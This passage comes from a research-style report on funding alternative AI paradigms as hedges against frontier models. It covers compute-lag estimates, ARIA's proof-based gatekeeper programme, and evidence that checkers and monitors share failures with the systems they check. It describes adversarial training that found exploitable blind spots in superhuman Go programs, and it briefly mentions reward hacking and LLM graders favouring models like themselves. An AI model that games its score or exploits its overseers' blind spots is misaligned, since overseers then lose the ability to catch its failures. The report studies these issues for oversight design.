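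The proposed NAIRR budget averages $433 million a year, about 1% of Anthropic's current bill. A paradigm that received all of it, and kept receiving 1% as the frontier's spending grew, would be two to three years behind the frontier. In December 2026, a two-year lag would mean matching the frontier of December 2024, when models that reason step by step before answering had only just appeared. Such a system would be a poor replacement for today's frontier models, but it might well be good enough for some of the other jobs.

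The logarithm also limits how much an error in f changes the lag. For example, Anthropic's bill includes the cost of serving customers, which does little to improve the next model. If only half of the bill counted, the alternative's share would double, but its lag would shrink by just four to six months.

The estimate is much more sensitive to its other assumptions, most of which favour the alternative. It assumes that both paradigms get equally good results from the same amount of computation. If the alternative needs k times as much, the lag grows by ln(k)/ln(G) years. The factor of 77 that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for the old LSTM networks would add about two years at G = 10 and three at G = 4. The estimate also assumes that the alternative benefits from technical improvements as fast as the frontier does. That is plausible for faster chips and their software, but doubtful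 for training recipes developed for text if the alternative learns from something else.

The budget also has to keep growing with the frontier's. Public funders have the most trouble with this, since governments tend to fix a sum for several years. In the case above, frontier spending grows fourfold a year, and a dollar buys everyone 2.5 times as much effective compute each year. An alternative with a fixed budget still improves 2.5-fold a year, but every year its share of frontier effective compute falls by three quarters and its lag grows by ln(4)/ln(10), or 0.6 years. A paradigm that starts two years behind, with 1% of the frontier's effective compute, would be 3.8 years behind after three years, with a share of about 0.016%.

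The NAIRR proposal's average of $433 million a year happens to equal what Anthropic spent on computing in 2023, the year the task force made the proposal. If Congress had funded it in full and on time, American researchers would have started with as much to spend as Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, but less than four years later they would have had about a hundredth as much.

G may not stay constant either. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A laboratory whose computing grows fourfold a year is taking a larger share of the world's chips each year, which cannot continue indefinitely. Speeding up chip production much would be difficult because the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI points out that a big acceleration would require dramatic economic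 changes. Slower growth makes the lag longer. At G = 2.5, a 1% share means a lag of five years, because the frontier would have taken five years to grow a hundredfold.

Growth could also speed up. Anthropic warned investors in its amended filing, which Rijo quotes, that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. The lag would then be shorter in years, with more progress in each year. The hundredfold gap in effective compute is the same in all these cases, and it is probably more useful than the lag in years to someone choosing a checker or a fallback.

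### Why followers do better than the formula

Z.ai offers a rough test of the formula. It spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, about 4% of what OpenAI spent in 2024. With that share, the formula gives a lag of 1.4 years at G = 10 and 2.3 years at G = 4. But in October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models. The spending figures are older than the model, cybersecurity is only one skill, and the leading laboratories' unreleased models are further ahead. Even so, a company with a few percent of the leader's budget seems to have stayed closer than its computing power alone would allow.

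The likely explanation is copying. Ideas spread through papers and rumours, and a follower can train its model on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. They also mention weaker evidence about Z.ai, whose earlier model GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, though it could have learned that from AI-written text on the web.

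Copying the leading paradigm helps a trailing one only to the extent that the two are similar. A recurrent language model can learn from a transformer's answers about as easily as another transformer can, but those answers are much less useful for training a model of physical dynamics. This creates an awkward trade-off for a donor who wants a hedge. The alternatives that can follow the frontier most cheaply are also the most likely to pick up its faults, because a system trained on a frontier model's answers may learn its mistakes along with its skills. Developers of the paradigms that seem most independent have to pay for more of their own experiments, and the formula probably underestimates how far behind those paradigms will be.

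### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA, a public funder, tried to keep up with the AI frontier through its Safeguarded AI programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, thought that the usual ways of testing AI could not establish that it was safe. Developers put a finite list of questions to a model, or pay skilled people to provoke it into bad behaviour. These tests can reveal problems, but even if they find none, a user may still try something that nobody tested. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that the probability of harm would stay within a stated limit in every plausible situation in which a system might operate.

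He proposed to get one from a "gatekeeper", which would work roughly as follows for something like an electricity grid:

1. Human experts and specially trained frontier models write a mathematical model of the grid and its surroundings, along with a precise definition of harm. People audit both.
2. Developers take a frontier model and train it further until it can run the grid and its behaviour is easy to verify.
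3. Another adapted frontier model searches for a proof that, with this controller in charge, the probability of harm stays below the limit in every starting condition that the mathematical model allows.
4. A small, simple program checks the proof, and the operator deploys the controller only if the proof is valid.

Dalrymple's example of a limit is a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI's control harms someone who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing. If proving everything in advance is too hard, the operator could check each action as it comes up. The controller may act only if a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

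The guarantee applies to the mathematical model, so if the experts leave out something that matters, a valid proof can accompany a dangerous controller. Dalrymple wanted people to audit the models for this reason. He also quoted Sutton's bitter lesson as a reason to build a general language for such models and let AI help fill in the details, rather than expect experts to write down everything about the world by hand.

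In this report's terms, the gatekeeper is a checker. Dalrymple also wanted it to change what people use, and wrote that a system's safety does not matter "unless it is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". He hoped that countries and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside workflows with such guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they could rationally agree to this if the arrangement would make unrestricted AI safe within 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

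Five percent is far below the capability parity that the sceptic demands. The bar can be that low because an agreement would stop people from switching to something better. Without an agreement, very few people would use a gatekept system worth 5% of its competitor.

### The £18 million competition

The programme had three parts: one to build the mathematical language and software tools, one to do the machine learning, and one to try the results on real problems such as supply chains and clinical trials. ARIA planned to give the machine-learning work to a single organisation, with a grant of £18 million for 2026 and 2027.

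ARIA started with a smaller round. Its first call for applicants, *Safeguarded AI* (April 2025), offered £1 million in total to up to five teams, which would spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA warned that it might in the end "choose to fund zero teams". It thought the finished technology could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it was as particular about the organisation as about the science. The full call, published under the same title in June, restricted the grant to UK-based non-profits, excluded universities from hosting the work directly, and asked for at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders. Applicants had up to 10 pages for technical plans and up to 40 for governance, security, hiring and finance.

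In one of its technical questions, ARIA asked applicants to choose measures of progress and predict how these would change over two years, both from their own work and from general improvements in AI. An honest applicant who expected rapid general progress might have had to predict that the grant would make little difference.

ARIA reached that conclusion itself. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had also exceeded expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop "to come online soon by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology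 officer asked why they didn't stop the process immediately, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple said this happened close to the 1 October application deadline, so the decision was probably some weeks old when ARIA explained it.

ARIA also cut back the part of the programme that would have tried out gatekeepers. It had planned a second round of projects on physical systems, partly to show that developers could offer AI as specific applications with guarantees, not only as general-purpose chat. An update in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that ARIA dropped the round because frontier capabilities had advanced faster than projected and because events had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

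### The new plan

In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as director, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*. She moved the £18 million into tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove mathematically that it does what it should. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and made resilience the new aim, meaning software and infrastructure that are harder to attack or break.

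The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects. Ammann's main precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter that carried people. But the effort of writing the proofs grew steeply with the size of the system. AI could greatly reduce that effort, and a small checking program can confirm the proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.

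The change makes sense given how long each kind of work would have kept its value. The lag formula also gives the length of a lead. If specialised training makes a model as good at some task as a general model with m times its effective compute, general models catch up after ln(m)/ln(G) years. A fivefold advantage lasts about eight months at G = 10 and 14 months at G = 4. To stay ahead for the whole two-year grant, the team would have needed a 100-fold advantage at G = 10 or a 16-fold one at G = 4.

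This is a little too harsh on the cancelled work, because the team could have repeated its training on each new frontier model, and its data and methods might have stayed useful. But verification tools don't have to compete with frontier models. Dalrymple argued in the interview that better models make the tools more valuable because they can prove more with them. He also expected frontier companies to train their models on the tools, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of test cases. That would spread the tools quickly, but it would also mean that a safety programme was helping to make frontier models more capable, a drawback he did not discuss when he called the arrangement a win-win.

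It is still unclear how good the forecast behind the change was. Frontier models have become very good at mathematics and software. But Dalrymple's evidence was mainly about software, and the cancelled team was also supposed to produce mathematical models of messy physical systems and controllers with guarantees. These have not come from frontier progress alone. Ammann writes that proving outright that a neural network will keep a power grid stable may not be tractable, and suggests training AI to find simpler mathematical evidence that is easier to check.

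### What kind of alternative ARIA gave up

ARIA, a government agency, cancelled work that the frontier had overtaken. This doesn't prove that trailing paradigms aren't worth funding, because the work was a set of improvements to frontier models, not a separate paradigm. ARIA called it an "alternative pathway" to safe AI, yet in the same document it told applicants that they would mostly copy an existing frontier model and train the copies further for different jobs.

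The reason for building on frontier models was practical. The grant was £9 million a year, or about $12 million, roughly 0.03% of Anthropic's present computing bill. Even under the formula's generous assumptions, a team training a rival from scratch with that money would have been three and a half to six years behind. Starting from a frontier model removes most of that lag but gives up independence. If frontier models share a hidden fault, a system built on one may inherit it. The proof checker would still reject invalid proofs, but a faulty AI assistant could mislead the people who write the mathematical model. The new programme has some of the same exposure, and one of Ammann's open questions is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

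So the case is little evidence of how brain-like AI or world models would fare with a large budget, but it is better evidence about timing. If a funder pays for a capability that frontier AI is likely to gain anyway, the funded work may be obsolete before the grant ends. ARIA apparently worried that this could happen within two years.

The second reason for the change of plan seems to me more damaging to the original idea than the first.

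## Whether different designs fail differently

A donor who pays for a separate paradigm, rather than building on frontier models as ARIA planned to, accepts a longer lag in the hope of avoiding those models' faults. This makes sense only if systems with different designs tend to fail on different occasions. Researchers have tested that idea on ordinary software, Go programs and language models. In each case the systems shared more failures than one would hope, though how many they shared depended a lot on what was different about them.

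### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In the 1980s some engineers tried to make software reliable by having several people write the same program separately and using the majority output. They called this N-version programming. A simpler form, with two programs that check each other, controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310. Engineers expected large gains because they assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

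Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, a specification for part of an anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar points, check 15 conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests, so that the screening would not remove the same common mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

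Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. They would have done so about 126 times if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some pairs failed together much more often than others. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed all of them too. If the two had failed independently at their individual rates, they would have shared 0.3 failures on average. By contrast, the program with the most failures, 9,656, shared only 15 with a Virginia program that failed 1,149 tests, close to the 11 expected under independence.

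Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. Two findings count against the reasonable worry that the students made similar mistakes because they had similar training. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all turned up at both universities, and the programmer with the most experience of such systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others also made. A bigger limitation is that they tested one short program for one problem, and they did not claim the result would hold for all software.

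### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

About half of the faults in the 27 programs affected two or more of them. For example, each program sometimes had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two values. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second one failed, so did the first. The programmers made the same mistake without copying each other because the problem contained a case that is easy to overlook.

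Eckhardt and Lee gave this a mathematical form. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x, so that θ is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so the programs will almost certainly fail together more often than that. Suppose each program fails on 2% of inputs overall, but all the failures fall on a tenth of the inputs, where each program fails 20% of the time. Both fail on 0.4% of inputs (a tenth of 20% × 20%), which is ten times the 0.04% that independence predicts.

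The formula changes if the two programs come from different methods, A and B, with different hard inputs:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two fail together less often than independent systems would. In the example above, if A's hard tenth and B's hard tenth did not overlap, the two would never fail together. So a donor who wants a hedge should look for a paradigm for which different inputs are hard, and it doesn't much matter how separately its developers work.

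Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to AI coding agents, in 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The main cause was a mistake in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages. Among pairs of failing programs from different coding tools, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

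Voting still helped: a single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. But more than half of the 387 is due to one program that failed 10,469 times, which any two good programs can outvote. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share, and nearly a third of the possible trios still failed, about 416 times each on average, mostly because of the circle.

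### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

All those programs came from people or models with broadly similar training. In the game of Go, researchers tested the effect of changing the design of the AI itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines search with a neural network trained through self-play, and it plays better when it examines more positions.

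Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could also use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training therefore rewarded whatever worked against this one opponent, even if it was bad Go. The first version tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and trained the adversary again.

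The next version found a deeper fault. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Human amateurs beat the adversary, but it won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, already enough to play much better than any human. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour.

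Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs from other teams. These figures probably understate how widespread the fault is. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the adversary's games and beat Leela Zero with it, and others have since used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

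### Changing the network

The vulnerable programs all used, or probably used, convolutional networks. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network learns to use local information to judge whether a group is safe, and that this fails when the group forms a large ring. A commenter on the forum post *Go has been un-solved* guessed that such a shortcut would give the right answer in over 99.9% of cases. Rings are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so training would hardly ever penalize the shortcut.

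In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the first half of this explanation by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which uses attention to relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch on its own games. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it is just short of superhuman when it searches 32,768 positions per move.

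The transformer had the same weakness. After some retraining, the adversary won 78% of games against it, even when the transformer searched 65,536 positions per move. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games at a lower search setting, not much below its 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another team's convolutional program. The search settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the transformer was hardly more different from KataGo than ELF OpenGo was.

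A commenter on the forum post *Beyond the Board*, who had earlier blamed convolutions, conceded the point but noted that the attack on the transformer looks distinct. It tends to crowd the board and leave small groups inside the ring. I doubt that this difference matters much, because an adversary stops searching once it finds an attack that works, so which variant it finds is partly luck. However, Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would not have the weakness.

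They think the likeliest remaining cause is self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never meet an opponent that sets out to build rings. Two defences made attacks harder but did not rule them out. KataGo's developers began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary stopped winning, but a retrained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, then won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

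Amateur Go players have no trouble judging the ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo misjudges. They are far weaker than KataGo, but they learned the game differently, from other people and from explanations, and they have different blind spots. In these positions, a club player would be a better check on KataGo than Leela Zero would.

### A poor player as a fault-finder

KataGo came out in 2019, and professionals have used it to study Go. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the ring weakness before their adversary did. KataGo's strength helped hide the weakness, since ordinary opponents lost long before they could stumble on it. The adversary is a much weaker Go player, but it found the weakness because it was trained specifically to beat KataGo.

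The adversary was nowhere near parity, yet it produced information about KataGo that the strongest players in the world had not. This is a problem for the sceptic's argument that a trailing system changes nothing until it reaches parity. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder example with language models, in which larger models were trained on the answers of smaller ones. The small model got some questions right that the large model got wrong even after training on the correct answers. On those questions, a large model trained on the small model's answers scored 42%. So the small models had some knowledge that the larger models lacked.

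Although the Go adversary was weak at Go, training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. At the same ratio, an adversary for a frontier language model would cost tens of millions of dollars. Some attacks need much less computation. The adversary that tricked KataGo into passing took 0.13%, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that doesn't require training an adversary to find situations in which game-playing agents blunder.

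The adversary also needed free access to a copy of KataGo, a huge number of practice games and an unambiguous score. A laboratory could provide the equivalent of the first two for a language model. An unambiguous score is harder to provide, because it may be very difficult to tell whether a model's advice was subtly harmful, and an adversary can only learn to provoke failures that somebody or something can recognise.

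### Mistakes that language models share

Most evidence on shared errors among language models comes from multiple-choice exams, where it is easy to see whether two models chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a second set, mostly with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

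Kim and colleagues then estimated how much of the agreement on the second set goes with having the same developer or the same base architecture. Sharing a developer adds 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture adds 7.6. But two models of average accuracy that share neither still agree on about 40% of their joint mistakes, three times the chance level. Buying from a different company therefore removes only a small part of the overlap. (Most of these "architectures" are variations on the transformer, so the estimate says little about designs that are further away.)

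Part of the agreement may be harmless. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on a "mistake" that is actually correct. Bad answer keys probably don't explain most of the agreement. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models, whose errors correlated at about 0.65 on the more robust measures. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them made little difference. Tempting answers matter more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

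Better models share more of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured this with a score that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a score of 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Scores were higher in the more accurate groups. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with their own measure.

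The mistakes of trailing systems overlap less, but that doesn't necessarily make these systems useful, because a weak model often has to guess, and random guesses differ from other models' answers without adding information. The models in both analyses are also about two years old and well short of today's frontier. The coding agents that Ron and colleagues tested are much more recent, and they still shared the mistake about circles.

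Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of up to 39 others. The graders gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba gave a small Qwen model 71% and a large Llama model from Meta 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

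### Data, objective and architecture

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests three possible causes: the models learned from much of the same internet text, their developers tuned them on human ratings, and all of them are transformers. Because the models share all three traits, comparing them cannot show which of these an alternative would have to change to fail differently.

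Architecture is the easiest thing to vary, but changing it alone seems to make little difference. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues concluded that switching to Mamba, one of the newer recurrent designs, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that transformers and other language models pass through the same stages as they train. Their predictions first resemble word frequencies, then statistics of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) concluded that a Mamba-type model and a transformer move information around differently, but that the statistics of the training data largely determine which concepts they represent. Models that represent similar concepts are less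 likely to make very different mistakes, though their mistakes may not be identical.

Different designs do fail differently on some tasks. For example, following a ball hidden under one of three shuffled cups requires updating a running state at each step, as recurrent networks do. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), a transformer learned the training examples of a similar task but failed on new ones, while one type of recurrent network stayed accurate for 1,000 steps in every run. A recurrent model could therefore be a useful check on a transformer for such tasks, but an operator would have to know in advance that the frontier system's weakness comes from its architecture.

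The training objective (what training rewards) probably matters more, but the evidence is thinner. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes converge more strongly among models tuned to follow instructions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes such convergence to training models to give answers people prefer. Text diffusion models would be an interesting test because they learn to fill in missing words throughout a passage, not just to predict the next one, but nobody seems to have measured how far their mistakes overlap with those of ordinary language models.

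More radical differences in method can change how models fail even when the data are the same. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained several kinds of model to predict house prices in California. Two methods based on decision trees made closely correlated errors, as did two neural networks. The study found more widespread correlations among language models than among image classifiers and attributed them to the transformer, although shared training text would explain them about as well.

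The alternatives discussed so far differ from an ordinary transformer language model roughly as follows:

| Alternative | Data | Objective | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent language model | Same | Same | Different |
| Text diffusion model | Same | Partly different | Often a transformer |
| World model trained on video | Different | Different | Often similar |
| System that learns only from its own experience | Different | Different | Can be similar |
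| Hand-written rules | None | None | Different |

On this evidence, a recurrent language model is a poor hedge. World models and systems that learn from experience look more promising, even if they contain transformers, but they gain the least of the alternatives from copying the frontier.

All these experiments measured mistakes, and misalignment may not behave the same way. The objective still deserves attention, because a recurrent network, a transformer or almost any other learner would have the same incentive as the boat-racing programs to circle for points if the score rewarded it. Even a system with a new objective can share a failure that comes from the task itself. If a frontier model and its checker both use a definition of harm that leaves something out, both may approve the same harmful action, however differently they are built.

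Testing cannot show whether two systems fail independently when the failures are the rare, catastrophic ones people worry about most. Suppose two systems each fail catastrophically once in 10,000 uses. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million uses. Distinguishing this from once in a million would take several million realistic trials. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made this argument at NASA about software that must almost never fail. Anyone who claims that two AI paradigms will not fail together catastrophically therefore has to argue from how they were built, and Butler and Finelli thought such arguments were too weak to justify assuming independence.

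## Replacing the frontier: neural networks, world models and brain-like AI

Of the four jobs a trailing system can do, only replacement requires it to catch up with the frontier. Neural networks did this. They trailed other methods for years, supported partly by modest public money, then overtook them and are now the frontier. Yann LeCun hopes to do the same with world models, and the safety researcher Steven Byrnes fears that somebody will do it with a design modelled on the brain.

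### How neural networks caught up

Even while they trailed, neural networks were good at a few things. LeCun's networks could read handwritten digits, and at one point they read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, by one estimate in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But they did badly on larger, more complicated images. By 2008 many researchers had switched to other methods, and most people in computer vision thought a good system needed features designed by experts.

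CIFAR, a Canadian research institute funded mostly by governments, was one of the few funders that stayed interested. It had supported Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto since 1987. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded it to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which received about $10 million over ten years. Mel Silverman, the official who recommended it, was a physician by training, which probably helped because most computer scientists at the time thought the idea was hopeless.

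The reversal came in 2012, in an annual competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants' programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and a program made an error if its five best guesses didn't include the right one. Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that their error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They reached 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of only 18.2%. Within a year or two, most of the field had switched to neural networks.

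CIFAR's money mainly kept people in the field and in touch with each other, so there were people who knew how to use neural networks when they became practical. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) lists LeCun among the programme's early members and describes a summer school that began with 28 participants in 2005 and has since had more than 2,700.

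The money did not pay for the labelled pictures and computation that made the method practical. AlexNet differed little in design from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in his 1998 network. Training it took far more labelled pictures and computation than anyone had in 1998, so giving LeCun ten times as much money then would probably not have produced AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton call the pictures the "essential missing ingredient". They came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li started while hardly thinking about neural networks. Her group expected the labelling to take 18 years until it found that it could hire people through an Amazon website, which cut the time to two. The computation came from Nvidia's graphics chips, which the company had spent billions of dollars making usable for scientific work. Nvidia turned Hinton down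 when he asked for a free graphics card.

How much difference CIFAR made is also hard to say. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun credit it with keeping neural network research alive, according to a newspaper article quoted in ArnoldIT's *Neural Networks Finally Have Their Day*, but they were its grantees. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also worked on neural networks while they were out of favor, attacked the three for citing each other heavily and neglecting other people's inventions. He has a point, since the AlexNet paper itself describes its design as somewhat similar to that of an earlier network by Schmidhuber and four colleagues. Without CIFAR, neural networks would probably have broken through anyway, perhaps a little later. Still, $10 million is a small price for even a modest chance of speeding up something that important. In 2017, after the method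 had clearly worked, the Canadian government announced C$125 million for a national AI strategy, according to the BBC's *Vector Institute is just the latest in Canada's AI expansion*.

Two conditions made catching up much easier in 2012 than it would be now. First, the leading methods were hardly improving. On the 2010 version of the test, the best error rate had fallen only from 28.2% to 25.7% by the time AlexNet scored 17.0%. Second, a convincing demonstration needed little hardware. Krizhevsky trained the network in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Language models are now improving quickly, and a paradigm that hopes to overtake them will need far more hardware than Krizhevsky used if it requires anything like the same amount of computation as they do.

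### AMI Labs

LeCun now has much more money than CIFAR's grantees had. In late 2025 he left Meta, where he had run an AI research group that also developed the Llama language models, and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that in March 2026, when the company was less than three months old, it raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. The $1.03 billion is a hundred times what CIFAR spent, but it would cover Anthropic's computing bill for only about nine days.

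The investors are presumably hedging against a stall, or hoping to get rich. LeCun thinks that language models are a dead end and that a system needs to understand the physical world, a view he defended at a conference in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The largest laboratories are unlikely to make this bet at scale. Fast Company's *The AI industry's massive bet on transformer models may not be enough* argues that they have put so much money into language models that they have little room to invest seriously in anything fundamentally different.

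AMI's approach is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which LeCun proposed in 2022. The motivation is that video is much harder to predict than text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but a video has far too many possible next frames for anyone to do the same. If a camera films a car driving past trees, a model might predict where the car will be in a second, but not how each leaf will have moved. A model that tries to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the leaves, and LeCun has called pixel prediction the wrong problem.

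A JEPA predicts a summary of the missing part instead. Training works roughly as follows:

1. Developers take a video clip and hide part of it.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns the visible part, x, into a list of numbers, which is its representation.
3. An encoder also turns the hidden part, y, into a list of numbers.
4. A third network, the predictor, tries to guess the second list from the first.
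5. Training adjusts the networks to make the guess more accurate.

If E is the encoder and P the predictor, the error to reduce is

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can leave out whatever is impossible to predict, so the representation tends to keep the position of the car and drop the movement of the leaves. But if the encoder gives every clip the same list of numbers, the predictor is always right and the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and one way to prevent it is to add a penalty when different clips get representations that are too similar.

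Pascale Fung of AMI claims that this gives JEPA a structural advantage over world models that generate images, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁*. The results so far are encouraging, but JEPA is a long way from replacing any existing approach. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that in late May 2026, researchers close to LeCun posted papers that supported JEPA's training target but also showed that current models are brittle. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…* (2026), a French news article, covers a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published on 29 October, in which a small, "well-fed" model represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size.

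If the 660-fold difference in size carries over to practical tasks, systems of this kind could be very cheap to run. But a system with a better internal picture of the world won't necessarily do a job better. In September an AMI executive said that the company was still in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI has explored applications in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. Even if its models succeeded completely in factories, language models would still be used to write code and do AI research, which is where many people expect a catastrophe to start. To replace language models there too, AMI's models would have to become good at tasks that have little to do with video.

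### Planning with an explicit objective

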